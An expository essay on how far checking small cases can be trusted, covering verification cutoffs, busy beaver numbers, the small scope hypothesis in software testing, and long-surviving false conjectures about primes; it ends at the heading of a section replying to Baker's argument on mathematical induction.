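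The outer group is in its last state after 4, 9 and 14 broadcasts of "a". The inner process is in its second state after 4 broadcasts, its first after 9 and its last after 14. By then, 14 processes have dropped out. The error also requires the inner process and one remaining member of the outer group, for a total of 16 processes. With 15 processes, the fourteenth broadcast removes the last member of the outer group, so testing every size from 1 to 15 reveals no error.

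If the cycles have p and q states, and p and q have no common factor, the error needs at least pq + 1 processes. Cycles of 99 and 100 states give a protocol with 202 states that works with 9,900 processes and fails with 9,901. A model checker could not check nearly that many processes by brute force. When Jaber and colleagues verified models of seven distributed applications with increasing numbers of processes, every model exceeded the 30-minute limit with more than nine processes.

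The cutoff grows far faster for more elaborate protocols. Jaber and colleagues conclude from an earlier proof about broadcast protocols that the size of the cutoff is not a primitive recursive function of the size of the process. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. Almost every function in everyday use is primitive recursive, including sums, products, powers and factorials.

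Donald Knuth's arrow notation helps to show how a function can be computable without being primitive recursive. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 2↑3 = 2³ = 8. Two arrows give a tower of powers, so 2↑↑3 = 2^(2^2) = 16 and 2↑↑4 = 2^16 = 65,536. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 2↑↑↑3 = 2↑↑(2↑↑2) = 2↑↑4 = 65,536. With four arrows, 2↑↑↑↑3 is a tower of 65,536 twos. Any fixed number of arrows gives a primitive recursive function, but the sequence 8, 16, 65,536, …, which gains an arrow at each step, is not primitive recursive because it eventually overtakes every function that is. A program can still compute each term in principle, and the same is true of the cutoffs for broadcast protocols.

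### The busy beaver function

The busy beaver function extends the question from systems of processes to any claim whose cases a program can check one at a time. An n-state Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with n internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, the machine's current state and the digit it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, or whether it halts. In 1962, Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on a tape of zeros and eventually halts.

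Suppose a machine with k states tests a claim for 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halts at the first counterexample. If it is still running after S(k) steps, it will never halt, so the claim is true for every number. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps, but S(25) is far too large for this to be practical.

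But no program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Nor can a program compute an upper bound on S(n) for every n, because running a machine for more than S(n) steps would also show whether it halts. Aaronson notes in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that the busy beaver numbers therefore grow faster than any computable sequence.

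| Number of states | Most steps before halting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) |

Blanchard and colleagues, a largely amateur online collaboration, found the fifth value by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, rather than by first calculating a bound and then using it. They wrote programs that proved this for whole groups of machines, but 13 needed individual proofs. One of those 13 runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an infinite loop. We now know that a five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever, but only because the collaboration had already proved that the remaining machines never halt.

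The history of the six-state record suggests that observed running times can be badly misleading. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the longest known run was about 10^36,534 steps in 2010 and more than 10↑↑15 in 2022. Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025) points out that the universe has too few atoms to write out even the 2022 bound at one digit per atom. In June 2025, a contributor known as mxdys raised the bound to 10↑↑11,010,000 and, nine days later, to the figure in the table, which is still the record.

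At the end of October 2026, 1,303 six-state machines remained undecided on mxdys's list. One known obstacle is a machine called Antihydra. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Probabilistic arguments suggest that it never will, but nobody has proved it.

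If ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S for machines above a certain size. Mathematicians can build a machine that searches through every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove that this machine runs forever, so it cannot prove the value of S for that number of states or any larger number. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists ever smaller machines of this kind, from 7,910 states in 2016 to 432 in August 2025 and 215 in October 2026. Several people used AI models to find or formally verify the most recent ones. The smallest number of states for which ZF cannot prove the value of S is between 6 and 215, but nobody knows exactly what it is.

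### Finding the cutoff for one system

These results rule out a method that works for every system, but a method can still work for many. Jaber and colleagues give conditions that a program can check quickly on the description of a process. Roughly, a process must be able to reach the state of interest without needing other processes to be in particular states, and a process diverted from its path to that state must be able to return to it. If the conditions hold, a claim that m processes are never in that state together has a cutoff of m. In their smoke-alarm protocol, at most two detectors should report a fire, so checking three detectors is enough. The seven applications had cutoffs between 2 and 5, and each took less than 18 seconds to verify. If the conditions fail, as they do for the protocol that needs 16 processes, the system may still have a small cutoff, but this method doesn't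 find it.

Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, study protocols in which processes interact in pairs. They use "cut-off" in a different sense, to mean a size at or above which every network can bring all its processes to a final state. Some protocols have no such cut-off. For example, if processes can finish only by pairing off, no network with an odd number of processes can bring them all to a final state. They prove that a program can always decide whether a given protocol has a cut-off. If one process acts as a leader with its own instructions, though, the running time can exceed any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

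Hanna, Basu and Rajan (2009), in *Behavioral Automata Composition for Automatic Topology Independent Verification of Parameterized Systems*, search for the cutoff directly. Their method first works out everything a single process could do if its surroundings could send it any message at any time. It then builds the system with two processes, then three, and so on, stopping at the first size k where a process can actually do all of this. Larger systems cannot add any new behavior for that process, so k is a cutoff for claims about one process, or about two processes that depend on each other.

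Hanna and colleagues prove that if the search stops, it has found the smallest cutoff. This cutoff can be lower than the one a general theorem provides, because it has to cover only one template. For claims about two processes in a simple token-ring protocol, they find a cutoff of 2, while Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem gives 4.

But the search may never end. In the ring that simulates a two-counter machine, the controller could reach the instruction to stop if its surroundings sent it false reports about the counters, so the maximum includes that behaviour. If the machine actually runs forever, that behaviour does not occur in a ring of any size, and the search keeps moving to larger rings. Someone who has watched it reach a ring of 1,000 processes cannot tell whether it will ever end.

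## Do software faults usually appear in small cases?

Engineers rarely have a proved cutoff for the software they write. Many rely instead on the small scope hypothesis, the empirical claim that most faults in a design show up in some small instance. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, built the design-checking tool Alloy around this idea and describes it in *Alloy* (2019).

An Alloy user describes a design in logic and states a property it should have. For a filing system, the property might be that no folder is ever inside itself. The user also chooses a scope, which limits the number of objects of each type. With a scope of five, Alloy checks every arrangement of up to five folders, five files and so on. One relation among five objects, such as "is inside", has 25 possible links, each present or absent, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities. Five such relations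 have 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷. Alloy covers them all by translating the design and the property into a formula for a SAT solver, a program that can rule out huge numbers of combinations without trying them one by one.

If the solver finds no counterexample, the property holds for up to five objects of each type, but it may still fail for six. Jackson's evidence for the hypothesis is that in many case studies, people checked a design at several scopes and later found that a small scope would have revealed every fault they had discovered. But they would have missed any fault that needs thirty objects if they never checked beyond a scope of ten.

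### Planted faults

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves. Marinov, Andoni and colleagues (2003), in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, did this for ten data structures (ways of storing information, such as lists and trees). For each structure, a program created between 205 and 297 altered versions, each with a single symbol or name changed, such as "<" to "<=" or "left" to "right". The researchers then ran every version on every valid input up to a certain size and compared the results with those of the original.

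The share of altered versions that they caught rose quickly with the size of the inputs:

| Largest size tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 58.2% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Search tree | 26.1% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 92.6% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Red-black tree | 5.5% | 28.7% | 61.1% | 78.2% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

For the search tree, size 7 meant 41,300 tests, which took about a second. Eight of the ten structures ended above 90%, and the other two ended just below. Some of the surviving versions are not faulty, because the change doesn't affect what the program does.

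One of the planted faults shows why a handful of nodes is usually enough. To delete an item that has branches on both sides, the search-tree program replaces it with the largest item in its left branch. A loop finds that item by moving right, one node at a time. In the altered version, the loop goes back to the same node on every pass, so it works when one pass is enough but never ends when more are needed. The smallest tree that needs two passes has six nodes: the deleted item, one on its right, one on its left, and a chain of three leading right from there. (Marinov and colleagues say five, but the program they print needs six.) Trees with a longer chain fail in the same way.

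Testing every small input also compared well with testing a random sample that included larger ones. For each structure, the researchers tested every input up to one size below the largest, then the same number of inputs drawn at random from all those up to the largest size. The complete set of smaller inputs caught more faults than the sample for five structures, the same number for three and fewer for two.

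*On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar experiment on 20 programs in a very different kind of language, in which the programmer writes rules that a solution must obey and a solver finds the solutions. One of the programs colours the nodes of a graph so that neighbours get different colours. Inputs with up to two nodes and colours in total caught 22% of its altered versions, those with up to three caught 43%, and those with up to four caught 95%. In general, the size needed was only a little more than the number of fixed names in the program plus the largest number of variables in any one rule. This makes sense if most faults lie in a single rule, because a few objects are then enough to trigger the fault.

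But the share did not always rise smoothly. For a program that solves a labyrinth puzzle, Oetsch and colleagues caught 6% of the altered versions at size 6, 7% at size 7 and 94% at size 8. A tester who stopped at size 7 after finding almost nothing new would have missed most of the faults. There is also no general way to know when to stop, because Oetsch and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether passing every test up to a given size makes a program correct, even for a very simple class of these programs.

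### Failures in distributed systems

Planted faults may differ from the ones programmers actually make. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. For each failure, they worked out the smallest number of machines needed to produce it.

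One machine was enough to produce 37% of the failures, two were enough for 84%, and three for 98%. Three machines were also enough for 98% of the 48 catastrophic failures, which affected all or most users. Yet the failures typically occurred on large clusters. One took down a cluster of 4,000 machines, though fewer than ten would have been enough to produce it.

A failure in HDFS, which stores files in blocks and keeps copies of each block on several machines, is typical. It needs one machine that keeps the index and two that store data:

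1. A user uploads a block while only one storage machine is running. The index machine labels it version 100 and puts it on a list of blocks that need another copy.
2. The user adds to the block, which becomes version 101, but the list still has version 100.
3. The second storage machine starts. The index machine asks the first one to copy version 100 to it, and the first one refuses because it only has version 101.

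The block therefore stays on a single machine, and if that machine breaks, the data is gone.

Three machines are easy to set up, but a tester also has to find the right events. Yuan and colleagues report that 77% of the failures needed more than one event, and that the order mattered in 88% of those. Most of the failures needed no more than three events, but these often had to meet specific conditions, such as a write to one particular block. Large clusters have more varied workloads and more breakdowns, so such combinations occur in them more often. A month without trouble on a small cluster is therefore much weaker evidence than a search through every sequence of three events on the same machines.

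### Faults that appear only at scale

Only one of the 198 failures needed more than 1,024 machines. In that failure, the number of clients connected to Redis exceeded the operating system's limit on how many connections a program can have open at once. The operating system returned an error that Redis did not handle properly, and the whole cluster hung. No test that stayed below the limit could have triggered the error.

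A much more widespread fault of this kind affected binary search, a standard method of finding an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. It calculates the middle position as (low + high)/2, where low and high are the ends of the remaining part. The formula is mathematically correct, but Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, whose maximum is 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647. If the sum is larger, it wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks up a position that doesn't exist. This can happen once a list has more than 2³⁰ items, or about 1.07 billion.

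*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes how this fault lay in Java's standard library, in code Bloch had written, for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The same fault had been in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* for two decades, even though Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it. In his proof, Bentley treated the midpoint as the average of two whole numbers and overlooked the limit on their sum. One fix is to calculate low + (high − low)/2, which never exceeds high.

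TimSort, a sorting method that Tim Peters designed for Python in 2002, had a less obvious threshold. Java and Android later adopted it, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of devices use it. TimSort divides a list into runs, stretches already in order, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the unmerged runs in a table. The merging is supposed to ensure that each run in the table is longer than the next two together. Run lengths would then grow so fast from the end of the table to the beginning that even the longest list Java allows would need fewer than 40 entries. Java's programmers therefore gave the table 40 slots.

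However, the program checked the rule only for the last three runs in the table. Suppose the table contains runs of 120, 80, 25 and 20 items, which obey the rule, and the program adds a run of 30. This breaks the rule because 25 is less than 20 + 30, so the program merges the 25 and the 20 to get 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three runs now obey the rule because 80 is more than 45 + 30, so the program moves on, even though 120 is less than 80 + 45.

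The program still sorts this list of 275 items correctly, though its table can become slightly longer than the programmers expected. For a carefully constructed list of 67,108,864 items, the table needs 41 slots and the program crashes. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues found the fault in 2015, 13 years after Peters designed the method, when they tried and failed to prove the Java version correct. An earlier crash report had led Java's developers to enlarge the table used for shorter lists, but they had not changed the merging.

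Python's developers then corrected the check, while Java's enlarged the table again, to 49 slots, relying on a claim by de Gouw and colleagues that two consecutive runs could never both break the rule. In *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018), Auger, Jugé and colleagues disproved this claim with a sequence of runs totalling only 303 items. They then constructed a list that needs 50 slots, which crashed the repaired Java version too.

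Timeouts can also create thresholds. Suppose a cluster treats any machine as dead after ten seconds of silence. Suppose also that whenever a machine leaves, each remaining machine stops sending messages for n² × 0.0001 seconds while it updates its records, where n is the number of machines. The update takes a hundredth of a second with 10 machines and one second with 100. With 317 it takes slightly more than ten seconds, and healthy machines start to declare each other dead.

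### Bringing the fault into range

In each of these cases, the program contains a constant that small inputs never reach: the largest integer, the length of a table, the number of connections or the length of a timeout. A tester who knows about the constant can often make it smaller.

Binary search, for example, fails on a list of five items if the program uses four-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7. The positions are 0 to 4, and we look for the last item. The program tries position 2, then position 3, and is left with low = high = 4. To find the midpoint, it adds low and high and halves the sum. The sum is 8, which wraps round to −8, so the program looks for an item at position −4. A tester who tries every list of up to five items is certain to find this fault, but would miss it if the program used 32-bit integers.

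The same approach works for Redis. If a tester lowers the connection limit to ten, the eleventh client triggers the error. Yuan and colleagues give a similar example from HBase, which splits a table in two once it grows past a certain size. Testers can expose faults in the splitting code by forcing a split on a small table, without accumulating months of data.

A tester can find the TimSort fault with the 275 items above by checking after every merge that the whole table obeys the rule. Checking only whether the list comes out sorted would take 67 million items in a very unusual arrangement to reveal anything wrong. Java also extends short runs to at least 16 items in all but very short lists, and a tester can reduce this minimum too. Without it, runs of 14, 10, 3, 2 and 4 items, 33 in total, are enough to break the rule.

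Shrinking a constant can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. If a tester cuts the timeout in the cluster example from ten seconds to a hundredth of a second, the fault appears with 11 machines, but an ordinary network delay might also look like a dead machine. A bigger problem is that the tester has to know which constants matter. Bentley and Bloch were both experts on binary search, and neither noticed that the size of an integer mattered.

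### Faults that nobody has triggered

Yuan and colleagues' figure of 98% describes failures that users ran into and reported. A fault that appears only with 10,000 machines cannot be in the sample if nobody has run the software on that many. A survey of failures in Java's library in 2000 would probably have missed the fault in binary search for the same reason. The figure can also change as people run the same software on larger inputs. As Bloch points out, a list of a billion items was inconceivable when Bentley wrote the textbook, but they were common at Google by 2006.

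Experiments with planted faults do not depend on user reports, but they can also miss faults that appear only in large cases. Another of Bloch's corrections to binary search is to write the midpoint as (low + high) >>> 1, which halves the sum correctly even if it has wrapped round. Changing ">>>" to ">>", a single-symbol change like the ones Marinov and colleagues made, brings back the original fault. The altered version would pass every test on lists of up to a billion items, so an experimenter could easily conclude that the change was harmless.

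Marinov and colleagues had to make a similar decision about the red-black tree, where about 30 of the 293 altered versions survived. They could not confirm by inspection that all the ones they examined were harmless, so they also tested the survivors at size 8. All survived again, which made the researchers more confident that the changes made no difference. They may be right, but their reasoning already assumes that a real fault would have shown up in a small case.

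## How long can a false pattern in the whole numbers survive checking?

A false pattern in the whole numbers can hold for at least the first 10¹⁹ cases, as one famous pattern about primes does. Mathematicians have proved that this pattern eventually fails, but nobody can name a number at which it does.

Other false patterns fail much sooner. The polynomial n² + n + 41, which Leonhard Euler made famous, gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A tester could have predicted a failure by n = 41, because 41 then divides all three terms. The same argument works for any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. If its value at n is a prime p, its values at n + p, n + 2p and so on are all multiples of p. So no such polynomial gives only primes, unless it gives the same prime every time.

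In his 1988 article *The Strong Law of Small Numbers*, Richard Guy half-jokingly explained early coincidences by saying that there are too few small numbers for all the uses people want to make of them. Many different rules have to share the same few values, so some agree for a while by chance. For example, mark some points on a circle and join every pair with a line, making sure that no three lines meet at one place inside the circle. With 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, the lines cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31 regions, not 32. The number of regions is a polynomial of degree 4 in the number of points, and it matches the doubling sequence only for one to five points.

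Guy's law doesn't explain patterns that last for millions or billions of cases. Three famous examples come from the study of primes.

### Pólya's problem

In 1919, George Pólya sorted the whole numbers by whether they have an odd or an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three factors and belongs to the odd group, while 1 has none and belongs to the even group. Of the numbers up to 20, twelve are in the odd group and eight in the even group. Pólya conjectured that, among the numbers up to any point from 2 onwards, the even group is never larger than the odd group. According to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011), his numerical evidence consisted of calculations up to 1,500.

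Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958 without finding a specific failure. Nipissing University's *Computers vs. Proof* (2017) reports that the failure was then estimated to lie beyond 10³⁰⁰. Two years later, R. S. Lehman found a far smaller one at 906,180,359. Tanaka later showed that the even group first takes the lead at 906,150,257, by 453,075,129 to 453,075,128. Pólya's calculations had covered less than two millionths of the distance to that first failure. *Sign Changes of the Liouville function on quadratics* (2011) notes that the lead then switches between the groups infinitely often.

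### The Mertens conjecture

Franz Mertens made a related conjecture in 1897. It leaves out every number with a repeated prime factor, such as 12. Among the remaining numbers up to x, M(x) is the count of those with an even number of prime factors minus the count of those with an odd number. Up to 20, the counts are five and eight, so M(20) = −3. Mertens conjectured that M(x) lies between −√x and √x for every x greater than 1. According to Odlyzko and te Riele's *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, he called this "very probable" on the basis of a 50-page table of values up to 10,000.

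R. D. von Sterneck extended the table to five million and proposed that M(x) stays within √x/2, half the earlier limit, for all x above 200. This first fails at x = 7,725,030,629, where M(x) is 43,947 and √x/2 is 43,946.08. That is about 1,500 times as far as he had checked.

No computation has found a failure of Mertens's own claim. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (Johnston and Trudgian, 2025) reports a computation by G. Hurst in which M(x) stays within 0.571√x of zero for every x from 33 to 10¹⁶. Yet Odlyzko and te Riele proved in 1985 that M(x) rises above 1.06√x and falls below −1.009√x, each infinitely often. Their proof doesn't identify any x at which this happens. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (Kim and Nguyen, 2025) gives the best upper limit on the first failure, e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits.

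### The number of primes

The number of primes up to x is written π(x). The logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates π(x) very well. This integral is the area under the curve 1/log t up to x, where log is the natural logarithm. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and li(x) gives about 78,628. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that the estimate was always slightly too high and checked this up to three million. *Skewes' problem* (Nicely, 2009) lists later checks up to 10⁸, 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴. The inequality π(x) < li(x) has now been confirmed up to 10¹⁹, according to *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (Revers, 2025).

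In 1914, long before most of these checks, John Littlewood had already proved that π(x) and li(x) swap the lead infinitely often. The proof gave no indication of where. Stanley Skewes found the first upper limit in 1933, by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. It was

10^(10^(10^34)).

In 1955 Skewes found a limit that didn't need this assumption, with 964 in place of 34. Lehman reduced it to about 10¹¹⁶⁵ in 1966, and later work lowered it to about 1.397 × 10³¹⁶. Revers calculates that, close to that size, π(x) is larger than li(x) for more than 4.6 × 10¹⁵⁴ whole numbers in a row, but nobody knows exactly where the run begins.

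| Pattern | Disproved in | Holds at least up to | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya: the even group never leads | 1958 | 906,150,256 | 906,150,257 |
| Von Sterneck: M(x) stays within √x/2 of zero for x above 200 | 1960 | 7,725,030,628 | 7,725,030,629 |
| Mertens: M(x) stays within √x of zero | 1985 | 10¹⁶ | below e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹) |
| Gauss: π(x) is less than li(x) | 1914 | 10¹⁹ | below about 1.397 × 10³¹⁶ |

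### A bias and many waves

These patterns last so long because of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It equals zero at infinitely many points whose real part lies between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all these points have real part ½. The positive imaginary parts of these zeros, written γ, begin with 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01.

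Each zero contributes a wave to the number of primes. If we divide π(x) − li(x) by √x/log x, the formula that Revers uses gives roughly

−1 − 2 sin(14.13 log x)/14.13 − 2 sin(21.02 log x)/21.02 − …

There is one wave for every positive γ, and there are also corrections that shrink as x grows.

The −1 is a constant bias that arises because li(x) estimates the number of primes up to x plus half the number of squares of primes, plus smaller contributions from higher powers. About 2√x/log x of the numbers up to x are squares of primes, so li(x) tends to exceed π(x) by half of that, or √x/log x. For x = 10¹⁸ this is 24.1 million. The actual gap is 21.9 million, so the scaled difference is about −0.91, close to the −1 that the bias alone would give.

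Without the bias, the pattern would have failed very early. A related function, ψ(x), adds up log p for every power of a prime p up to x, so it includes the squares of primes, which π(x) leaves out. The difference ψ(x) − x has the same waves but no comparable bias. According to *On the first sign change of θ(x) − x* (2014), it changes sign 24 times before x reaches 100.

π(x) overtakes li(x) only when the waves add up to more than 1. The largest wave is only 0.14 high and the next about 0.10. If no others contributed, the 21 largest waves would all have to be near their peaks at the same x to cancel the bias.

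Checking more numbers is a very slow way to find such an alignment, because the waves depend on log x. The largest wave completes a cycle each time x grows by a factor of 1.56, so checking every number up to a trillion covers about 62 cycles, and checking the next trillion adds fewer than two. Nine-tenths of the numbers up to 10¹⁹ lie above 10¹⁸, yet checking them adds only about five cycles to the previous 93. The smaller waves go through more cycles, but there are so many of them that a good alignment is rare.

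Lehman got around this by using the formula to search for places where the waves align, instead of counting primes. Given enough accurate zeros, a computer can add up the waves near x = 10³¹⁶ as easily as near x = 10²⁰. Revers used the same approach to look for earlier crossings and found 13 places below 10³¹⁶ where the waves nearly overcome the bias. Where they come closest, near 10¹⁹⁰, the calculated total is −0.03. Revers thinks that any earlier crossing is probably at one of these places, and that ruling them all out would be very difficult.

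Pólya's problem has a similar structure. The even group's lead, divided by √x, is a bias of about −0.68 plus waves with the same frequencies but different heights. The waves first outweigh the bias at x = 906,150,257.

In the Mertens conjecture, M(x)/√x has no bias. It is a sum of waves, apart from corrections that vanish as x grows, and the conjecture fails if the waves ever add up to more than 1 or less than −1. Odlyzko and te Riele estimate that the sum is typically about 0.17 in size and very rarely exceeds 0.5. The 54 largest waves would only just add up to 1 even if they all peaked together.

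### A disproof without a counterexample

Odlyzko and te Riele set out to align 70 waves whose heights add up to about 1.08. Suppose each wave has to be within a twentieth of a cycle of its peak. At a randomly chosen x, one wave is that close with probability 1/10, so 70 independent waves are all that close with probability 1/10⁷⁰. We would therefore expect to search values of log x up to about 10⁷⁰, which is too many for any computer to try one by one. An x of that size would have about 4 × 10⁶⁹ digits.

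They used lattice reduction instead, which turns the search for a good alignment into a search for short vectors in a grid with many dimensions. Te Riele had earlier run an older method for several hundred hours of computing time, reached only 0.86, and concluded that a disproof was unlikely with the technology of the day. Calculating the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits took 40 hours, and the new search then took about ten.

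Odlyzko and te Riele still had to connect these waves to M(x), since they had left out infinitely many smaller ones. They did so with a theorem based on work by Albert Ingham. It uses a weighted sum of finitely many waves, which amounts to an average of M(x)/√x over a range of x. If the average exceeds 1.06, some of the values being averaged must too. A sum of finitely many waves also returns arbitrarily close to any value it has taken, at larger and larger x. One good alignment therefore proves infinitely many failures, even though nobody can calculate M(x) at any of them.

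Kim and Nguyen improved the search for alignments and found their best one in about half a day on a single processor core. Kotnik and van de Lune had earlier estimated that the first failure would come near e^(5.15 × 10²³), by extrapolating from the growth of the peaks of M(x)/√x. Kim and Nguyen proved that a failure occurs much earlier, with an exponent about 26,000 times smaller. The checked values had therefore misled people about both whether the conjecture was true and how long it would last.

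### A pattern that held

The Riemann hypothesis also passed an enormous check, but it turned out to be true. Johnston and Trudgian cite a computation that confirmed it for every zero with imaginary part up to 3 × 10¹², which is about 12.4 trillion zeros by the standard counting formula. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof covering all the others in November 2026, and that several independent programs verified it.

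Before the proof, someone who only counted confirmed cases would have trusted the false inequality π(x) < li(x) more than the claim about zeros, because the inequality had passed about 800,000 times as many checks. But comparing these counts is meaningless, because checking one more zero is a very different test from checking one more whole number.

The Mertens conjecture is an even closer comparison, because it would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a slightly weaker limit on M(x): for any exponent above ½, such as 0.51, M(x) is at most some constant times x to that power. Mertens's claim uses the exponent ½ itself and sets the constant to 1. The known values of M(x) up to 10¹⁶ fit both claims, but Mertens's claim is false and the Riemann hypothesis remains unproven.

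Mathematicians had proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and these now hold unconditionally. They include the limit on M(x) above and two results about π(x):

- Although li(x) doesn't always exceed π(x), it does so on average. *On the average value of π(t) − li(t)* (2022) proves that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the integral of π(t) − li(t) from 2 to x is negative for every x above 2.
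- The gap between π(x) and li(x) is at most √x log x/(8π) for x from 2,657 onwards, where this π is the usual 3.14159…. Lowell Schoenfeld proved this on the assumption of the Riemann hypothesis, and *Harmonic numbers and the prime counting function* (2020) uses it. At a million, the limit is about 550 and the actual gap is about 130.

Skewes's limit from 1933 also becomes unconditional, but later work had already replaced it with much smaller limits. The proof makes such work easier, because Revers's theorem includes an error term and two conditions that are unnecessary if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The proof doesn't change what we know about Pólya's problem, where the first failure was already certain.

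Rubinstein and Sarnak asked how often π(x) is less than li(x), measuring x on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts equally. They found that the inequality fails for only about 0.00000026 of the scale. *On variants of Chebyshev's conjecture* (2024) explains that they assumed the Riemann hypothesis and the linear independence of the γ's, which means that no exact relation with whole-number coefficients links them, such as one γ being the sum of two others. Alpöge's proof establishes only the Riemann hypothesis, so the result is still conditional on linear independence.

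### Are these failures typical?

The patterns of Pólya, Mertens and Gauss are famous because they lasted so long, which makes them a poor guide to how long false patterns usually last. Similar patterns about primes failed much sooner. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 7 and 11, tend to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1, such as 5 and 13. This pattern also has a bias and waves, but the primes with remainder 1 take the lead at 26,861, a counterexample that *On variants of Pólya's conjecture* (2026) credits to John Leech.

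A small change in a false claim can greatly alter how long it survives checking. One example is the claim that the count of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) never exceeds its usual estimate, which is an integral. *An analog of the Skewes number for twin primes* (2007) compares two starting points for that integral. The count first exceeds the estimate at the pair 1,369,391 and 1,369,393 if the integral starts at 2, but at 41 and 43 if it starts at 5.

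Some patterns with no known connection to these waves have also lasted a long time. In 1769, Euler conjectured that the fifth power of a positive whole number is never the sum of four other such powers, and he made similar claims for other exponents. According to Nipissing University's account, the first counterexample came in 1966: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. The numbers are small, but there are many combinations of four to try.

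The three famous cases also shouldn't count as independent evidence about patterns in general, since they all depend on the same zeros. Anyone who knows the explanation can construct more. For example, Büthe (2015), in *On the first sign change in Mertens' Theorem*, studied a formula for the sum of 1/p over all primes p up to x. In every calculation so far, the true sum has been larger than the formula's value, but Büthe proved that this fails for some x below 1.91 × 10²¹⁵.

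A list of known failures also leaves out any false pattern that fails beyond the reach of both computers and current proofs, because mathematicians would still regard it as an open problem. The list may therefore underrepresent the latest failures, even though it overrepresents late ones among the failures people have found. To estimate how often well-checked patterns fail, one would also have to count those that turned out to be true, and decide which of the many patterns people have tried should be included.

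Number theorists had reasons to doubt some of these patterns before anyone disproved them. In 1942, Ingham showed that the conjectures of Pólya and Mertens both imply that the γ's satisfy exact relations with whole-number coefficients. Without such relations, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to peaking together, and the total grows without limit. Nobody knew of a reason for such relations, and a search among the first few γ's found nothing to suggest them. Most experts therefore doubted the Mertens conjecture long before 1985, even though every computed value of M(x) agreed with it. They had no comparable reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis, which Odlyzko and te Riele described as widely expected to hold.

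## Are confirmed cases evidence when no theorem connects them to the rest?

Confirmed cases are usually some evidence for a claim about all whole numbers, but how much depends on how a counterexample would be likely to arise. Baker (2007) argued in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* that no number of confirmed cases, taken alone, gives any reason to believe the general claim.

Baker, a philosopher at Swarthmore College, has no objection to the same reasoning in science, where people see many black ravens and conclude that all ravens are black. The argument against it in arithmetic has five steps:

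1. People can only check "minute" numbers, meaning those they can write with ordinary digits and exponents, but without exponents on exponents.
2. Infinitely many larger numbers therefore remain that nobody can ever check.
3. The size of a number makes a difference to its properties.
4. Any sample of checked numbers is therefore biased.
5. So a run of confirmed cases carries no weight.

The third step comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who wrote in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that ordinary induction treats every place and time as equally good, but that a number's position in the series matters. Ranges of numbers also differ. From 200 to 299, 16 numbers are prime and none has more than eight prime factors. Near ten billion, only about four in a hundred are prime, and some numbers have many more prime factors.

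The most doubtful step is the inference that a biased sample carries no weight, since such a sample is usually weak evidence rather than worthless. Baker supported this step by adding that any finite sample is an infinitely small part of the whole numbers.

### Replies to Baker

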